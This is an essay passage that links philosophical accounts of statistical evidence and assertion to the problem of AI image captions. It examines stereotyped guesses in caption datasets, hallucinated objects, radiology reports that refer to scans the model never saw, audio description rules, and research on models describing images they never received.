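Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, offers a test that uses only the available evidence. Evidence gives a claim "normic support" if it would take more explanation for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. If the officer's testimony is false, there must be some explanation, such as a grudge or a lookalike, whereas if John is one of the 300 who paid, there is nothing to explain. In Smith's own, starker example, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, but the shop sold only one. The probability that Joe, one of the 100, stole his is 99%, but he could simply be the customer who paid.

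The test, like a default rule about what typically happens, concerns what is normal rather than what is frequent. It gives a graded answer for the woman at the desk. If the only evidence is that she is behind an ordinary office desk, her standing would need slightly more explanation than her sitting, but "she got up for the photographer" would be enough. If her elbows are on the desk and there is a chair behind her shoulders, her standing would need a much stranger explanation. The statistic that 90% of people photographed at desks are sitting gives no support on its own if her picture was drawn at random, because drawing one of the other 10% would need no special explanation.

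However, statistics can sometimes pass the test. Blome-Tillmann points out that 98% of insects are threatened by climate change but the bark beetle isn't, which calls for explanation. He then adapts the gatecrasher case. Luis, a 22-year-old political science student, is in the audience at a bullfight where again only 300 of 1,000 spectators paid, and activists claim responsibility for the gatecrashing in leaflets. Of people aged 20 to 25, 86% disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83% of people with his kind of academic background. If Luis paid, we would want to know why he came, whereas a protest would explain his presence. The evidence therefore gives normic support to his guilt, but it still seems wrong to hold him liable, because he might have paid to see his sister fight. Silva, in *Legal Standards of Proof*, accepts that statistics can give normic support and argues that Smith's solution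 can survive this.

The test cannot replace probability. Smith notes that many separate things can go wrong with an eyewitness's report. Any of them would explain a mistake, and together they may make one fairly likely, even when there is no sign of any of them. The test also conflicts with some convictions based on little more than a DNA match from a database, since a chance match needs no explanation. Smith allows that this might count against the test rather than the convictions. For a describer, the test works best as a check on evidence that is already strong. To assert "She is sitting", a describer needs both a high probability that she is and something in the picture that would need explaining if she were standing.

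### Statistics about people's roles

Luis's case is uncomfortable because the evidence against him is that people like him rarely go to bullfights. Inferring a person's occupation from their posture raises the same worry in machine descriptions. Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, discusses a consultant who visits a firm where almost every woman on the staff is an administrative assistant. He sees a woman in the corridor and concludes that she is an administrative assistant.

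Suppose 90% of the women in the firm's photographs really are assistants, and a captioning system labels every woman "an assistant". Then 90% of its captions are right, but it is wrong about every woman who is a manager, an engineer or anything else. Similarly, if the organisers sued every spectator, they would be wrong about all 300 who paid.

A real incident has shaped the philosophical debate. The historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a party at the Cosmos Club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Almost all the club's attendants were black, and few of its members were. Rima Basu and others argue that such cases call for "moral encroachment", the view that a belief needs more evidence to be justified if it might wrong someone. *The Specter of Normative Conflict* considers a restaurant where 90% of the valets are black, and points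 out that unjust social structures shape the patterns people observe. Relying on these patterns may then reinforce the beliefs that go with them. *The wrongs of racist beliefs* (Basu 2018) argues that people can wrong others by what they believe about them as well as by what they do.

Gardiner defends the opposing view, evidentialism, which holds that only evidence determines whether a belief is justified. In her view, one can accept that such beliefs are morally bad without raising the standard of evidence, and their moral status depends on the wider understanding they belong to. Evidentialists can easily explain the mistake in the Cosmos Club case, because Franklin pointed out that all the attendants were in uniform, so the guest had overlooked visible evidence against the belief. Another of Gardiner's cases is harder to explain. A waiter reads about a well-documented trend that black diners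 tip less on average, predicts that a particular black diner will leave a low tip, and turns out to be right. He has missed nothing obvious, so anyone who thinks he made a mistake must say whether it was evidential or moral.

A describer can often act without settling this dispute. Someone who accepts moral encroachment will say the firm's staffing figures don't justify the belief that the woman is an assistant. An evidentialist may think the figures justify a high degree of confidence, but can still object to publishing the label because of the harm it does when it is wrong. Some defenders of moral encroachment also stress that the harm accumulates when many people make the same mistake. One captioning system can make that mistake in every office photograph it processes. Both sides can accept a caption that reports a uniform or the title on a name badge but otherwise omits the woman's job.

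### Weighing benefit against cost

A decision-theoretic approach sets aside what kind of evidence the describer has and looks at the consequences of speaking. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, b the benefit of stating it if it is true, and c the cost of stating it if it is false. If silence is worth 0, stating the claim has an expected value of

pb − (1 − p)c

This is above zero when

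p > c / (b + c)

If a false statement does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, a claim needs a probability above 90% to be worth asserting. Mandelkern and Dorst's trade-off between accuracy and informativeness is similar. Thomson weighs what a listener would lose by relying on a false claim against what they would lose by ignoring a true one. Someone who asks whether there is cold chicken in the icebox usually risks only a wasted trip, so the speaker can answer from memory, but if a mistake would be terrible, the speaker should get up and look.

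A describer can also mark the claim as an inference. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unmarked "She is sitting" has b = 1 and c = 9, as above. "She is probably sitting" is less useful if true but less harmful if false, so let it have b = 0.6 and c = 1. The unmarked statement is then worth 10p − 9 and the marked one 1.6p − 1.

| Probability that she is sitting | Value if unmarked | Value if marked | Best choice |
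| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −3.00 | −0.04 | Silence |
| 90% | 0.00 | 0.44 | Marked |
| 98% | 0.80 | 0.57 | Unmarked |

A marked statement is better than silence when p exceeds 1/1.6, or 0.625. An unmarked statement is better than a marked one when 10p − 9 exceeds 1.6p − 1, which happens when p is above about 0.952. Between 0.9 and 0.952, an unmarked statement is better than silence, but a marked one is better than either.

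Higher stakes raise both limits. If an insurer will use the caption to decide a disability claim, the penalty for every error might be ten times as large. Marking then becomes worthwhile only above 94.3%, and the unmarked statement is best only above 99.5%. If silence also carries a penalty, because the reader needs some answer, the lower limit falls. In the original case, a penalty of 0.2 lowers it from 62.5% to 50%. If readers ignored "probably", so that a marked error also carried a penalty of 9, marking would never be the best choice. The describer should then stay silent up to 90% and write the plain sentence above that.

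The lottery is a serious problem for this calculation. If Bruce's ticket has a 99.99% chance of having lost, the same figures give the unmarked statement a value of 0.999 and the marked one only 0.6, so the formula favours telling him flatly that he has lost. A defender can reply that the calculation sets the cost of a mistake too low, since Bruce might throw away a winning ticket. A larger lottery doesn't weaken this reply if the prize grows in proportion to the number of tickets, because a mistake then becomes more expensive as fast as it becomes less likely, and the expected loss stays the same.

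But Bruce could object even if he had no decision to make, and Bert could complain even though he lost. The penalty c cannot account for these complaints, because it applies only when the statement is false. We could fix this by adding another penalty, d, for giving the reader a false idea of what the claim is based on. It applies whenever an unmarked statement rests only on statistics, even if the statement is true. The unmarked statement is then worth 10p − 9 − d. At certainty this is 1 − d, compared with 0.6 for the marked statement, so marking is better at every probability if d is greater than 0.4. That matches most people's reaction to the lottery. When the describer has evidence about the particular woman, d is zero and the original limits apply again.

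The repair brings back the problem Thomson and Smith were trying to solve, that of deciding which evidence is merely statistical. Consequences matter on the other side too. Kvanvig observes in *Norms of Assertion* that everyone in the debate about assertion accepts that it can be right to break the rule when a life is at stake.

### Whether a machine asserts anything

These rules are written for speakers who can know things, hold beliefs and answer for what they say, and it isn't obvious that a language model can do any of this. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless and that its users engage in a kind of make-believe that they mean something. Users can still learn about the world from the outputs through what he calls "quasi-testimony", which he connects with how people learn from scientific instruments. A thermometer's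 reading, for example, is usually a good reason to believe something about the temperature, even though the thermometer asserts nothing. Another argument starts from the idea that cooperative conversation requires mutual respect. If people do not owe a language model that kind of respect, then on this view it is not a partner in such a conversation and cannot assert anything.

Lackey's rule would need the least adjustment for machines. It requires that the claim be reasonable to believe, but Lackey argues that the speaker need not actually believe it. The knowledge rule would require something in the machine that counts as knowing.

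Even if a model cannot assert anything, a person may use it to assert something. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) discuss "proxy assertions", which AI systems can generate on behalf of human agents. A newspaper that prints a generated caption under a photograph looks like a clear case. Readers will hold the newspaper responsible for the caption, as they would if a staff member had written it, so the newspaper needs adequate grounds for it.

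Those grounds are often an accuracy figure, such as the system having been right about 95% of test pictures. That resembles the seat count at the rodeo, but Smith points out that attaching a reliability figure to an eyewitness's report does not turn the report into a mere statistic. Whether the caption is more than a statistic depends on how the system produced it. If the system wrote "sitting" because of the woman's elbows and the chair, a mistake would call for an explanation, such as poor lighting. But if it would have written "sitting" for anyone behind any desk, the caption adds nothing to the general statistic, and the editor who prints it is in the same position as Bruce's friend.

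Many captions reach readers without being checked by an editor, for example in an app that describes a blind user's photographs. The user cannot check whether a woman in a photograph is sitting, and no one at the company sees the picture. But the company decided in advance how confident the system must be before it mentions posture, and whether it writes "probably". Since no one else controlled those choices, the company should answer for them.

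## What captions add to pictures and what audio describers leave out

A captioning system might describe a woman behind a desk as "sitting" because of her elbows or because people behind desks usually sit. The reason depends partly on the captions it learned from. People wrote the captions in the standard training sets, and they often guessed.

One of these sets, Flickr30K, holds more than 30,000 photographs, each with five captions written by paid online workers. The workers had no information about where or why a picture was taken, so researchers assumed the captions would describe only what the image shows. Van Miltenburg (2016) checked this assumption in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* by looking through the pictures alongside their captions.

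Five workers captioned a photograph of a young blond woman and a bald man with his arms crossed, standing indoors and looking at each other. One worker wrote more or less that. The other four added things the image cannot show. Three of them made the man the woman's superior; two wrote that he was her boss and was scolding or criticising her, and one wrote that he was a manager talking to an employee about job performance. The fourth described two employees talking about work. None of the five mentioned the two soap dispensers in the picture.

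Van Miltenburg calls such additions unwarranted inferences and sorts them into six categories:

| Category | What the picture shows | What a caption added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity | A man and a woman face each other. | He is scolding her. |
| Ethnicity | A person has dark skin. | The person is African-American. |
| Event | People are sitting in a gym. | They are watching a game. |
| Goal | A man is fastening a climbing harness. | He wants to have some fun. |
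| Relation | Older people have children around them. | They are the parents. |
| Status or occupation | A man is in a workshop. | He is a graphics designer. |

The categories differ by topic, and each can contain strong and weak inferences. Gyms are mainly for sport, so "watching a game" is a fair default inference about people in one, although they could be at a school assembly. "Graphics designer" is only a possibility. Both count as unwarranted because van Miltenburg's test is whether we can tell from the visual data alone. By that test, "sitting" is also unwarranted for a woman whose legs are out of frame.

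Workers were also inconsistent about which visible details they mentioned. Of the 697 pictures whose captions contain the word "baby", 504 show a white baby, 66 an Asian baby and 36 a black baby. Workers described the baby as white or fair-skinned in five of the 504 pictures, just under 1%. They mentioned ethnicity in three of the 66 pictures of Asian babies (5%) and four of the 36 pictures of black babies (11%). The counts are small, and the search covered only certain phrases. Still, "white baby" would have been as accurate as "black baby", and readers of these captions would learn to assume that a baby is white unless told otherwise.

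Dutch and German captions show the same habit. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared English, Dutch and German captions for 1,014 of the same pictures. Dutch and German workers mentioned that someone was white only to contrast that person with someone else in the picture. Workers in all three languages suggested that an older woman in one photograph was a grandmother. One German worker described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians.

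The guidelines told the workers not to speculate, as van Miltenburg (2020) notes in *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions*, but they guessed anyway. A picture without context is hard to describe without filling in what is missing. The workers also didn't know what the captions were for, so they could not tell which details would matter. The 2017 comparison suggests that they also felt pressure to find something to say about dull pictures, because the people paying might reject a caption that was too general.

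### How a model learns to guess

A captioning model learns by predicting such captions one word at a time. At each step it receives the picture and the caption so far, and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares this forecast with the word the worker actually wrote, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log P(wₜ | image, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

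where wₜ is the worker's word at position t. The loss is small when the model gave high probabilities to the worker's words. It has no term for whether those words were true.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the training set has many pictures like the one of the bald man, and that after "a woman and her" 60% of workers wrote "boss" and 40% wrote "colleague". If the model gives "boss" a probability of p, its average loss at that word is

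−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.6. The model therefore learns to expect "boss" as often as the workers wrote it. If it then writes captions by always choosing the most likely word, every picture of this kind gets a boss, although four workers in ten never made that guess.

A model can also learn from accurate captions to add details that a picture doesn't show. In many photographs of people at desks, the captioner can see the chair or the bent knees and accurately writes "sitting". The model learns that "sitting" tends to follow "a woman" when the picture contains a desk. It may then write "sitting" for a woman cropped at the chest, and a reader can't tell from the caption alone whether her posture was visible.

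The usual way of testing captioning systems makes this worse. Developers score a caption by its similarity to the human ones, so a model can gain points by repeating the workers' guesses.

Captioning models can also add objects that usually occur with the ones in a picture. A model describing a laid table may correctly write "plate" and "knife". Because these words often appeared with "fork" in the training captions, "fork" now has a high probability, even if the picture offers little evidence of one. Once the model has written "fork", it uses that word to help predict what comes next, and may add "napkin" as well.

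A recent experiment tried to find where the picture loses out. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, gave vision-language models a photograph and a sentence with one word missing. In their example, the sentence says that some women are playing a game on a beach. The usual beach game is volleyball, but in the photograph the men are playing volleyball and the women are playing soccer. To measure the pull of the words alone, the researchers removed the picture and calculated

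P(volleyball) / (P(volleyball) + P(soccer))

For example, if a model gave volleyball 60% and soccer 10%, the score would be about 0.86. Across 2,839 items, higher scores were associated with fewer correct answers in all five models tested.

They then asked four of the models simpler questions about pictures where the text alone had suggested a wrong word. When Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, kept the wrong word after receiving the picture, it still recognised the right activity 93% of the time and who was doing what 88% of the time. But it rejected false alternatives, such as the women playing volleyball, only 16% of the time, compared with 60% when it had corrected its answer. So it often accepted both the true account and the false one that the text made seem likely. That makes it risky to check a caption by asking the same model whether the caption is right.

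### Counting objects that are not there

Researchers have mostly measured additions to pictures by counting objects, since people can agree on whether a fork is present more easily than on whether a man is a boss. CHAIR, a test from 2018, compares the objects named in a caption with those that people have marked in the picture. Its basic score is

objects named but absent / all objects named

POPE, a 2023 benchmark, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Half the questions are about absent objects. In the hardest version, the absent objects are ones that often appear with those in the picture, so a model that relies on which objects usually appear together will tend to answer yes.

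*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied CHAIR to captions that six models wrote for 5,000 photographs. The share of named objects that were not in the photograph ranged from 15.1% for Gemma-4-E4B-it to 26.2% for InstructBLIP-7B, an older model. For Qwen3VL-8B, released in 2025, it was 20.8%. All six are small models with open weights, so these figures don't describe the best systems of late 2026, but they show that the problem outlasted the models CHAIR was invented to test.

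Invented objects tend to come late in a caption. One explanation is that a model relies more and more on what it has already written, going from plate to fork to napkin. Another is that models name large, obvious objects first and leave small ones, which are harder to recognise, for later. When Chen and colleagues asked for the smallest and least obvious things first, invented objects could appear much earlier, which supports the second explanation.

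They also tested for the first kind of error by keeping the finished caption, replacing the photograph with a plain grey image, and checking whether the model still predicted the same invented object at that point in the caption. It still predicted some of the objects, which suggests that those came from the language and not from a misread part of the picture. It no longer predicted others, so both kinds of error occur.

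Object tests have limits that matter for descriptions. CHAIR matches words without regard to context, so it can mistake the colour orange for the fruit. It also does not check claims about motives or relationships. A caption could call the bald man a boss, a father or a police informer without naming any absent object.

CHAIR's results can be arbitrary, as descriptions of posture show. If a model writes that the woman at the office desk is sitting on a chair, and the desk would hide any chair, CHAIR will probably count an error. It won't count one for "She is sitting", which all but implies a chair but names no object except the woman.

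### X-ray reports that mention missing scans

Radiologists usually compare a new chest X-ray with the patient's earlier ones and write phrases like "heart size is stable". A model trained on their reports learns this wording. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022), Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar searched MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with their reports, for 18 words that radiologists use in comparisons. They found at least one in 76.3% of reports. "Unchanged" appeared in 28.5% and "stable" in 19.0%. Somewhat fewer reports actually make a comparison, because "change" can also describe a finding in a single image, as in "bony change".

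The radiologist had looked at two scans, but the model receives only the new one. A single image can't show that a heart has stayed the same size. The model can still reduce its loss by learning how often radiologists write "stable" about hearts that look like this one. Ramesh and colleagues examined one system that reported that the outline of the heart was "stable", and another that reported that parts of the chest were "unchanged".

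These statements are fabricated even if the patient's heart has not changed. They are more dangerous than an invented fork, since a doctor may take "stable" to mean that someone has compared the scans. A photo caption can make the same mistake by saying "The woman is still at her desk," because "still" implies an earlier look at her.

To stop the system from inventing comparisons with earlier scans, Ramesh and colleagues removed such comparisons from the training reports, using a second model that marked each word to keep or delete. Deletion works for a phrase like "no interval change from prior CT" but not for "heart size is stable", which also describes the heart's current state. The medical annotators who prepared the test reports had to rewrite such sentences to describe only that state. After retraining, the system's best score for similarity to these edited reports rose only from 0.2292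 to 0.2351, but that score measures the whole report and doesn't count invented comparisons separately.

*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found that 43.0% of the generated reports referred to earlier reports that the model had never received. When the researchers removed sentences with such references from the training data and trained again, the number fell by 99.8%, which is strong evidence that the model had learned to write such sentences from the training reports. A score for the accuracy of the clinical findings also fell by 4.0%, perhaps because some of the deleted sentences also described the current scan.

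*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) describes a different remedy, preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two outputs. For the training data, GPT-4 sorted each line of a report by whether it contained no comparison with earlier exams, some comparison or only comparison. It rewrote the mixed lines to keep only the description of the current scan. Radiologists helped to write examples for 37 further terms.

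Photo captions would be harder to clean than X-ray reports, because comparisons in X-ray reports use a fairly short list of words and no such list exists for guesses about people. "Sitting" is correct in most captions that contain it, so a program that deleted it everywhere would remove far more observations than guesses.

### Rules for describing to blind audiences

Audio describers have spent decades considering what to leave out. They narrate the visual parts of films, plays and television for blind and partially sighted people, usually in the gaps between lines of dialogue. The first formal service is generally thought to have begun in a Washington theatre in 1981.

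The American tradition of audio description is strict. In the standard example, given in training notes from the University of Illinois, a describer should say "he's clenching his fist" and not "he is furious". The notes sum up the rule as "What you see is what you say". Describers may call someone a mother or a brother only if they know of the relationship or the programme has established it. DCMP's *Description Key*, a guide for American educational videos, likewise calls for description "without personal interpretation, censorship, or comment".

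A clenched fist is evidence of fury, but it could also mean determination or pain, so the describer mentions the fist and lets the listener decide what it means. Joel Snyder, a leading American describer, defends this as a matter of equality, arguing that the blind viewer has the right to be "as clueless as the sighted one".

British practice was looser from early on. The ITC (2000), then Britain's regulator of commercial television, told describers that they "should not voice a personal opinion or interpret events". But on the same page it preferred "She narrows her eyes suspiciously" to "She purses her lips and narrows her eyes", because by the time a listener has worked out what the face means, the programme has moved on. This preference had some evidence behind it, since the guidance drew on viewing sessions with 200 visually impaired people and a trial television service in 1994.

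The ITC also drew distinctions that are useful for machine descriptions. Describers can say that a film is set in Paris if that is obvious, but if it is set nowhere in particular, they shouldn't identify a street they happen to recognise. They can call a sofa "moth-eaten" but not "hideous", unless its ugliness matters to the story. They can also fill a gap with a detail from an earlier scene that the current shot doesn't show, as when Hannibal Lecter's jailer in *The Silence of the Lambs* "fumbles for the pen he last had in Hannibal's cell".

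### The case against strict objectivity

Even those who believe in separating description from interpretation find it difficult to do. The ITC recommended "anxiously" and "jovially" as descriptive adverbs and warned against "clearly" and "instinctively" as interpretative. Mazur and Chmiel point out in *Audio Description Made to Measure* that "anxiously" is also an interpretation, because the describer has inferred how the character feels.

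They also doubt that a list of facial movements gives a blind listener what a sighted viewer gets. Raised eyebrows can go with anxiety, relief or surprise, depending on the rest of the face. A sighted viewer sees the whole expression at once, but a listener has to assemble it from parts. In one Polish film, two men in a limousine exchange surprised looks, and the gap in the dialogue is too short to describe their faces, so the describer can only name the surprise or leave it out.

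Mazur and Chmiel used written accounts of a six-minute film without dialogue to find out which interpretations come naturally. The accounts came from viewers in twelve language groups of 20 to 25 people. In the film, a boy on a bicycle takes a basket of pears from a man who is picking them. The boy later falls and loses his hat. Three other boys return it, and he gives each of them a pear. In 57.0% of the accounts the pears are a thank-you, and only 18.2% report the gift without interpretation. Taking the basket is stealing in 42.2% of the accounts, while 54.0% use neutral words. For each event, about 2% of viewers passed an open moral judgement.

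Mazur and Chmiel conclude that describers should think in terms of a scale from objective to subjective, and use the interpretations that sighted viewers commonly share. By this standard, a describer could mention thanks, but should say that the boy "takes" the basket. The describer should also leave out guesses about why he took it, such as one Italian viewer's suggestion that he was poor or perhaps hungry.

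However, common readings are not always warranted. Three of the five Flickr30K workers described the bald man as the woman's superior. Five people are a tiny sample, but 60% exceeds the 57.0% who interpreted the pears as a thank-you. The film gives better evidence for its popular reading, because viewers see the boys return the hat just before they get the pears. A film-maker also arranges events for audiences to interpret, and a wrong interpretation harms no real boy. The man and woman in the photograph are real people, and the workers did not know what jobs they had.

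Tor-Carroggio and Vercauteren (2020) report in *When East Meets West* that European guidelines have since moved away from opposing objective to subjective description. ADLAB, a European research project, published guidelines in 2015 that accept some subjectivity in all description. They let describers write "her eyes open wide", "she is amazed", or a combination, "her eyes open wide in amazement". The guidelines of the China Braille Library in Beijing still require objective language.

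A description that mentions both the eyes and the amazement takes a few more words, but a listener who doubts the amazement still knows what the eyes looked like. Machine captions could easily include both, because a description of a still photograph doesn't have to fit around dialogue.

### What blind readers want to know about people

Guesses about race, gender and disability can wrong the people in a picture as well as mislead the reader. Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, interviewed 25 people who use screen readers, software that reads a screen aloud. All were also non-binary or transgender, or were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, so they knew the problem both as readers of descriptions and as people who could be misdescribed. They wanted more information about appearance than they usually got, though several did not want it in every description.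 For 19 of them, it mattered particularly when a conversation was about identity.

They preferred descriptions to use people's own words for themselves. When a describer could not find out those words, 24 of the 25 thought concrete visual details were more appropriate than identity labels. Much as in the rule about the clenched fist, the describer would then report skin tone, hairstyle, clothing or a white cane, and leave the reader to draw any conclusion about race, gender or disability.

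Two participants thought the rule withheld information, and argued that a sighted describer who has made an assumption about someone's identity should share it. Another participant found visual details hard to use, and asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who has never perceived colour. A description that avoids every inference can therefore still tell its reader little.

Opinions on machine descriptions were more divided. Six participants favoured releasing AI descriptions of race, gender and disability, nine wanted developers to deal with bias first, and the other ten doubted that such descriptions were appropriate at all. Bennett and colleagues had deliberately recruited people whom AI often misidentifies, so these proportions may not hold for blind people in general. Seeing AI, an app that guesses the age and gender of people in photographs, had described one participant, who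 is neither a man nor a woman, sometimes as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man.

Newer apps give much more detail but have drawn similar complaints. In interviews for *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), users of Be My AI, which describes photographs for blind people, said they appreciated its descriptions of hair, age and ethnicity. But eight of them had received inaccurate or insensitive descriptions of identity, especially gender and age. One suggested "a woman with grey hair" instead of "an older woman".

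Reporting visible details doesn't remove every bias, because a describer must still choose which details to report. The University of Illinois notes reject the practice of mentioning race only for people who are not white, since it makes white the default. The Flickr30K workers followed this practice when they described babies.

### The rules applied to the woman at the desk

None of these rules deals directly with a cropped office photograph, but each suggests how a describer would treat the woman in it.

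| Rule | Her posture | Her mood or job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American training notes | Leave it out. | Describe her expression and clothes. |
| ITC | Probably leave it out. | Name an obvious mood, such as "smiles warmly". |
| Mazur and Chmiel | State it if sighted viewers commonly do. | Name a mood most viewers recognise, but no motive. |
| ADLAB guidelines | State it, ideally with the visible evidence. | Combine expression and mood. |
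| Preference of 24 participants in Bennett and colleagues | Not covered. | Give visible details in place of identity labels. |

The ITC entry is less certain than the others because the guidance allows extra help mainly on the grounds that a programme keeps moving. A reader can take as long as necessary over a photograph's description, such as "A woman is behind an office desk", so the describer has less reason to add that she is sitting.

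Mazur and Chmiel's approach would probably allow "A woman sits at her desk", because most sighted people would likely say so without noticing that they had inferred it. Under the ADLAB approach, the caption might read "A woman sits behind a desk, her elbows resting on it", if her elbows are visible. Neither approach justifies calling her an assistant.

The strict American rule loses less information here than it does with a face. "A woman is behind an office desk, visible from the chest up" gives the reader nearly everything a sighted viewer would use to infer her posture, without stating the posture itself. The reader can also tell why it is missing, which they couldn't if the caption simply omitted her legs.

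## What models say when the evidence is missing

A missing photograph is a harder case for a model than a cropped one, which still shows something to describe. If someone asks whether the woman in a photograph is sitting, but the upload fails and the model receives only the question, its only warranted reply is that it received no photograph.

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested how models answer questions about missing images. They wrote 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from brain scans to number plates, and sent them to models without any images. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 then flagged every answer that mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The "mirage rate" is the share of answers it did not flag.

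The models, which dated from 2025, included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The rate may include some answers without any description, since the judge looked only for signs of doubt.

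Small changes in wording made the problem worse. Developers who test models often tell them to base their statements on the visual evidence. When Asadi and colleagues added such an instruction, most models had mirage rates of 90–100%. The chat versions of the models were more likely than the versions developers use to report that an image was missing, but this difference disappeared when the prompt included the words "Number of attachments: 1".

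A question about "this X-ray" normally comes with an X-ray, so it is reasonable to assume by default that there is one. But an attached image would have added image data to the model's input, so the absence of that data is nearly conclusive evidence that nobody attached one.

### Inventing the whole picture

Asadi and colleagues distinguish a mirage from a hallucination. In their terms, a model hallucinates when it describes details that a real source doesn't support, such as a fork that isn't visible in a photograph of a laid table. In a mirage, the model invents the source itself and bases the rest of the conversation on it.

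Comparing a caption with its photograph can reveal an invented fork, but it may not reveal a mirage, which is a description of an image the model never received. Every detail in a mirage may be correct. If a user wrongly believes that a photograph of an office has uploaded, and the model replies "A woman is sitting at a desk", the reply is fabricated even if it matches the photograph on the user's screen.

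Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, including a chest X-ray, a heart trace and a picture of a mole, without providing any image. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered the normal results and the replies without a diagnosis. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

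These diagnoses are poor even as default inferences, because most moles are harmless. The prompt's false mention of an attachment and its request for a final diagnosis may have contributed to the skew. Asadi and colleagues also tested only one model this way, and others may diagnose disease less often. Still, a patient whose picture failed to upload could receive an alarming diagnosis with no sign that the model never received the picture.

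### Right answers without a picture

Models without images often answer correctly. To measure this, Asadi and colleagues divide a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

GPT-5.1 answered 877 of the 2,000 questions in a medical test correctly without images, or 43.9%. With images, it answered 65.5% correctly. Its mirage score, which is its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, was therefore 0.439 / 0.655 ≈ 67%. Across six tests, the four models had average mirage scores of 70–80%.

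The mirage score exaggerates how much a model can work out from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. The medical test offers five options per question, so random guessing would get 20% right and produce a mirage score of about 31%. But luck can't explain what happened when the researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same test, it beat the leading image-reading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The test's wording evidently contained enough clues for a model to do well without any medical images.

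Asadi and colleagues then told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three tests they tried. In a test covering 30 academic subjects, accuracy was lower with the warning in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

They argue that the two prompts lead the model to use different information. When told to guess, it reasons from what the question openly says, for instance by choosing the most common disease that fits the symptoms. Without the warning, it answers as it would in an ordinary test, and can also exploit hidden patterns in how the test's questions and options are written. Naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which supports this explanation.

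The explanation is plausible but unproven. The guessing prompt also asked GPT-5.1 to write down its reason, so the prompts differed in more than the missing image. The comparison does show that developers may underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image if they check only by asking it to guess.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that mirages come in two kinds. The first, which they call a textual bias, occurs when the model answers from the text alone. For example, if a question describes a heavy smoker who is losing weight, a model may choose lung cancer without using any image. The second, a spurious image, occurs when the text offers little help and the model's internal state resembles one produced by a picture. They suggest that better-written tests could reduce textual biases, but that reducing spurious images would require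 changes inside the model.

To measure how much a question's wording helps, they use the Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

If the question raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, PHI is log 3, or about 1.1. For Ovis2.5-2B, a small open model, the average PHI was 1.20 on the test of academic subjects and 0.30 on the medical test. On a set of short radiology questions, the average was −0.41, so the wording of those questions made the correct answer less likely than the bare prompt did. Mirages were still common on the radiology questions, which is why Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that the model was relying on a spurious image.

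Their other evidence comes from probes, small classifiers that try to predict something about a model from its internal numbers. In Ovis2.5-2B and the larger Qwen3-32B-VL, probes identified mirage-like answers with 72–75% accuracy on the radiology questions and 57–68% on the other two tests. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that the other tests produce a mixture of both kinds, which is harder for a single probe to recognise.

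However, the probes did not improve when questions that people need the image to answer were separated from those they can answer without it. The labels are also doubtful, because an answer counted as mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer with and without the image. A model that did use the image would get the same label if the image showed what the text had suggested. Ben-Levi and colleagues themselves call the division into two kinds a hypothesis.

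### Have newer models improved?

*Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reported that when OpenAI removed the images from questions about scientific charts, its earlier model o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. But Asadi and colleagues found mirages common in a group of models that included GPT-5. The two tests used different questions and may have used different reasoning settings, so a low rate on questions about one kind of image does not guarantee a low rate on others.

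The most recent comparison covers models from late 2026. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, removed the images from 1,116 questions about laboratory results and gave the questions to 28 models. Only 9.2% of answers said that the image was missing and declined to give a result. The average hides very large differences:

| Model | Said the image was missing | Correct without images | Correct with images |
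| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.7 | 51.2% | 12.8% | 37.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.0% | 19.9% | 53.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 24.5% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.0% | 20.9% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.8% | 31.4% | 54.9% |

OpenAI's models improved quickly, from 13.1% for GPT-5.5 to 48.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Google's did not, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached only 1.3%.

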